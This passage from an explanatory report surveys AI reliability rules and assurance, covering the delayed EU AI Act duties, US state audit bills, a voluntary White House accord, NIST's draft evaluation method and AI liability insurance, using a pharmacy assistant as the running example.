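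Firms do not have to comply with these duties yet. The duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

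The pharmacy assistant may not fall under Article 15. Drafting refill requests doesn't appear to be one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, so the assistant would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment. If the chain put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, the Act would treat the chain as the provider. The chain would then have to provide evidence of robustness for a model it can't inspect, which is another reason to settle the supplier's duties in the contract.

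American states have concentrated on the developers of the most capable models. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists Illinois's audit law, SB 315, among the measures OpenAI has supported. An audit can establish whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, so others don't have to rely on the developer's word. But a pharmacy can't learn from an audit how often the model gets a dose wrong unless the auditors also measure failures in that use.

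In California, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and would set rules for their independence, transparency and accountability. A companion bill, SB 813, would create a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks. Both had passed the legislature by 9 September 2026 and were awaiting the governor's decision. A register would help a pharmacy avoid an auditor who also works for its supplier, but it would not set a reliability standard for the AI systems being audited.

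Six companies signed a White House accord in September. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* describes it as a promise to "self-police". According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would break no law. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as part of carrying out the accord, so the accord may already have led to some real checking.

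The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, has published a draft method for evaluating AI systems called TEVV-Athlon. It is voluntary, but it may be the most useful official document for the pharmacy. Pan and colleagues summarise its four stages: state the purpose of the evaluation, design tests that fit the setting, take the measurements, and question the resulting evidence. A firm that followed them would produce evidence of reliability instead of a description of its procedures, but it would still have to choose its own acceptable failure rate.

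| Measure | Status | Evidence of reliability or documentation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Evidence of accuracy and robustness, with no set failure rate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Audits of developers, not a failure rate for each use |
| California AB 1405 | Awaiting the governor's decision on 9 September 2026 | Neither, since it sets rules for auditors |
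| White House accord | Voluntary | Controls and outside audit, with no set standard of reliability |
| NIST's TEVV-Athlon | Voluntary draft | A method for producing evidence |

Insurers could ask for more evidence than the law requires, because they pay when a system fails. Some have chosen to avoid the risk instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. If a pharmacy's insurer adopted the broadest exclusion, the pharmacy's ordinary policy might no longer cover an injury caused by the AI assistant's answer.

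Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy pays for certain losses if a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, so a buyer has to supply evidence of reliability before it can get cover. If the assessment found that an assistant gave wrong answers 5% of the time, and that rate stayed the same, the pharmacy would have to pay for the damage itself because the assistant's performance had not declined.
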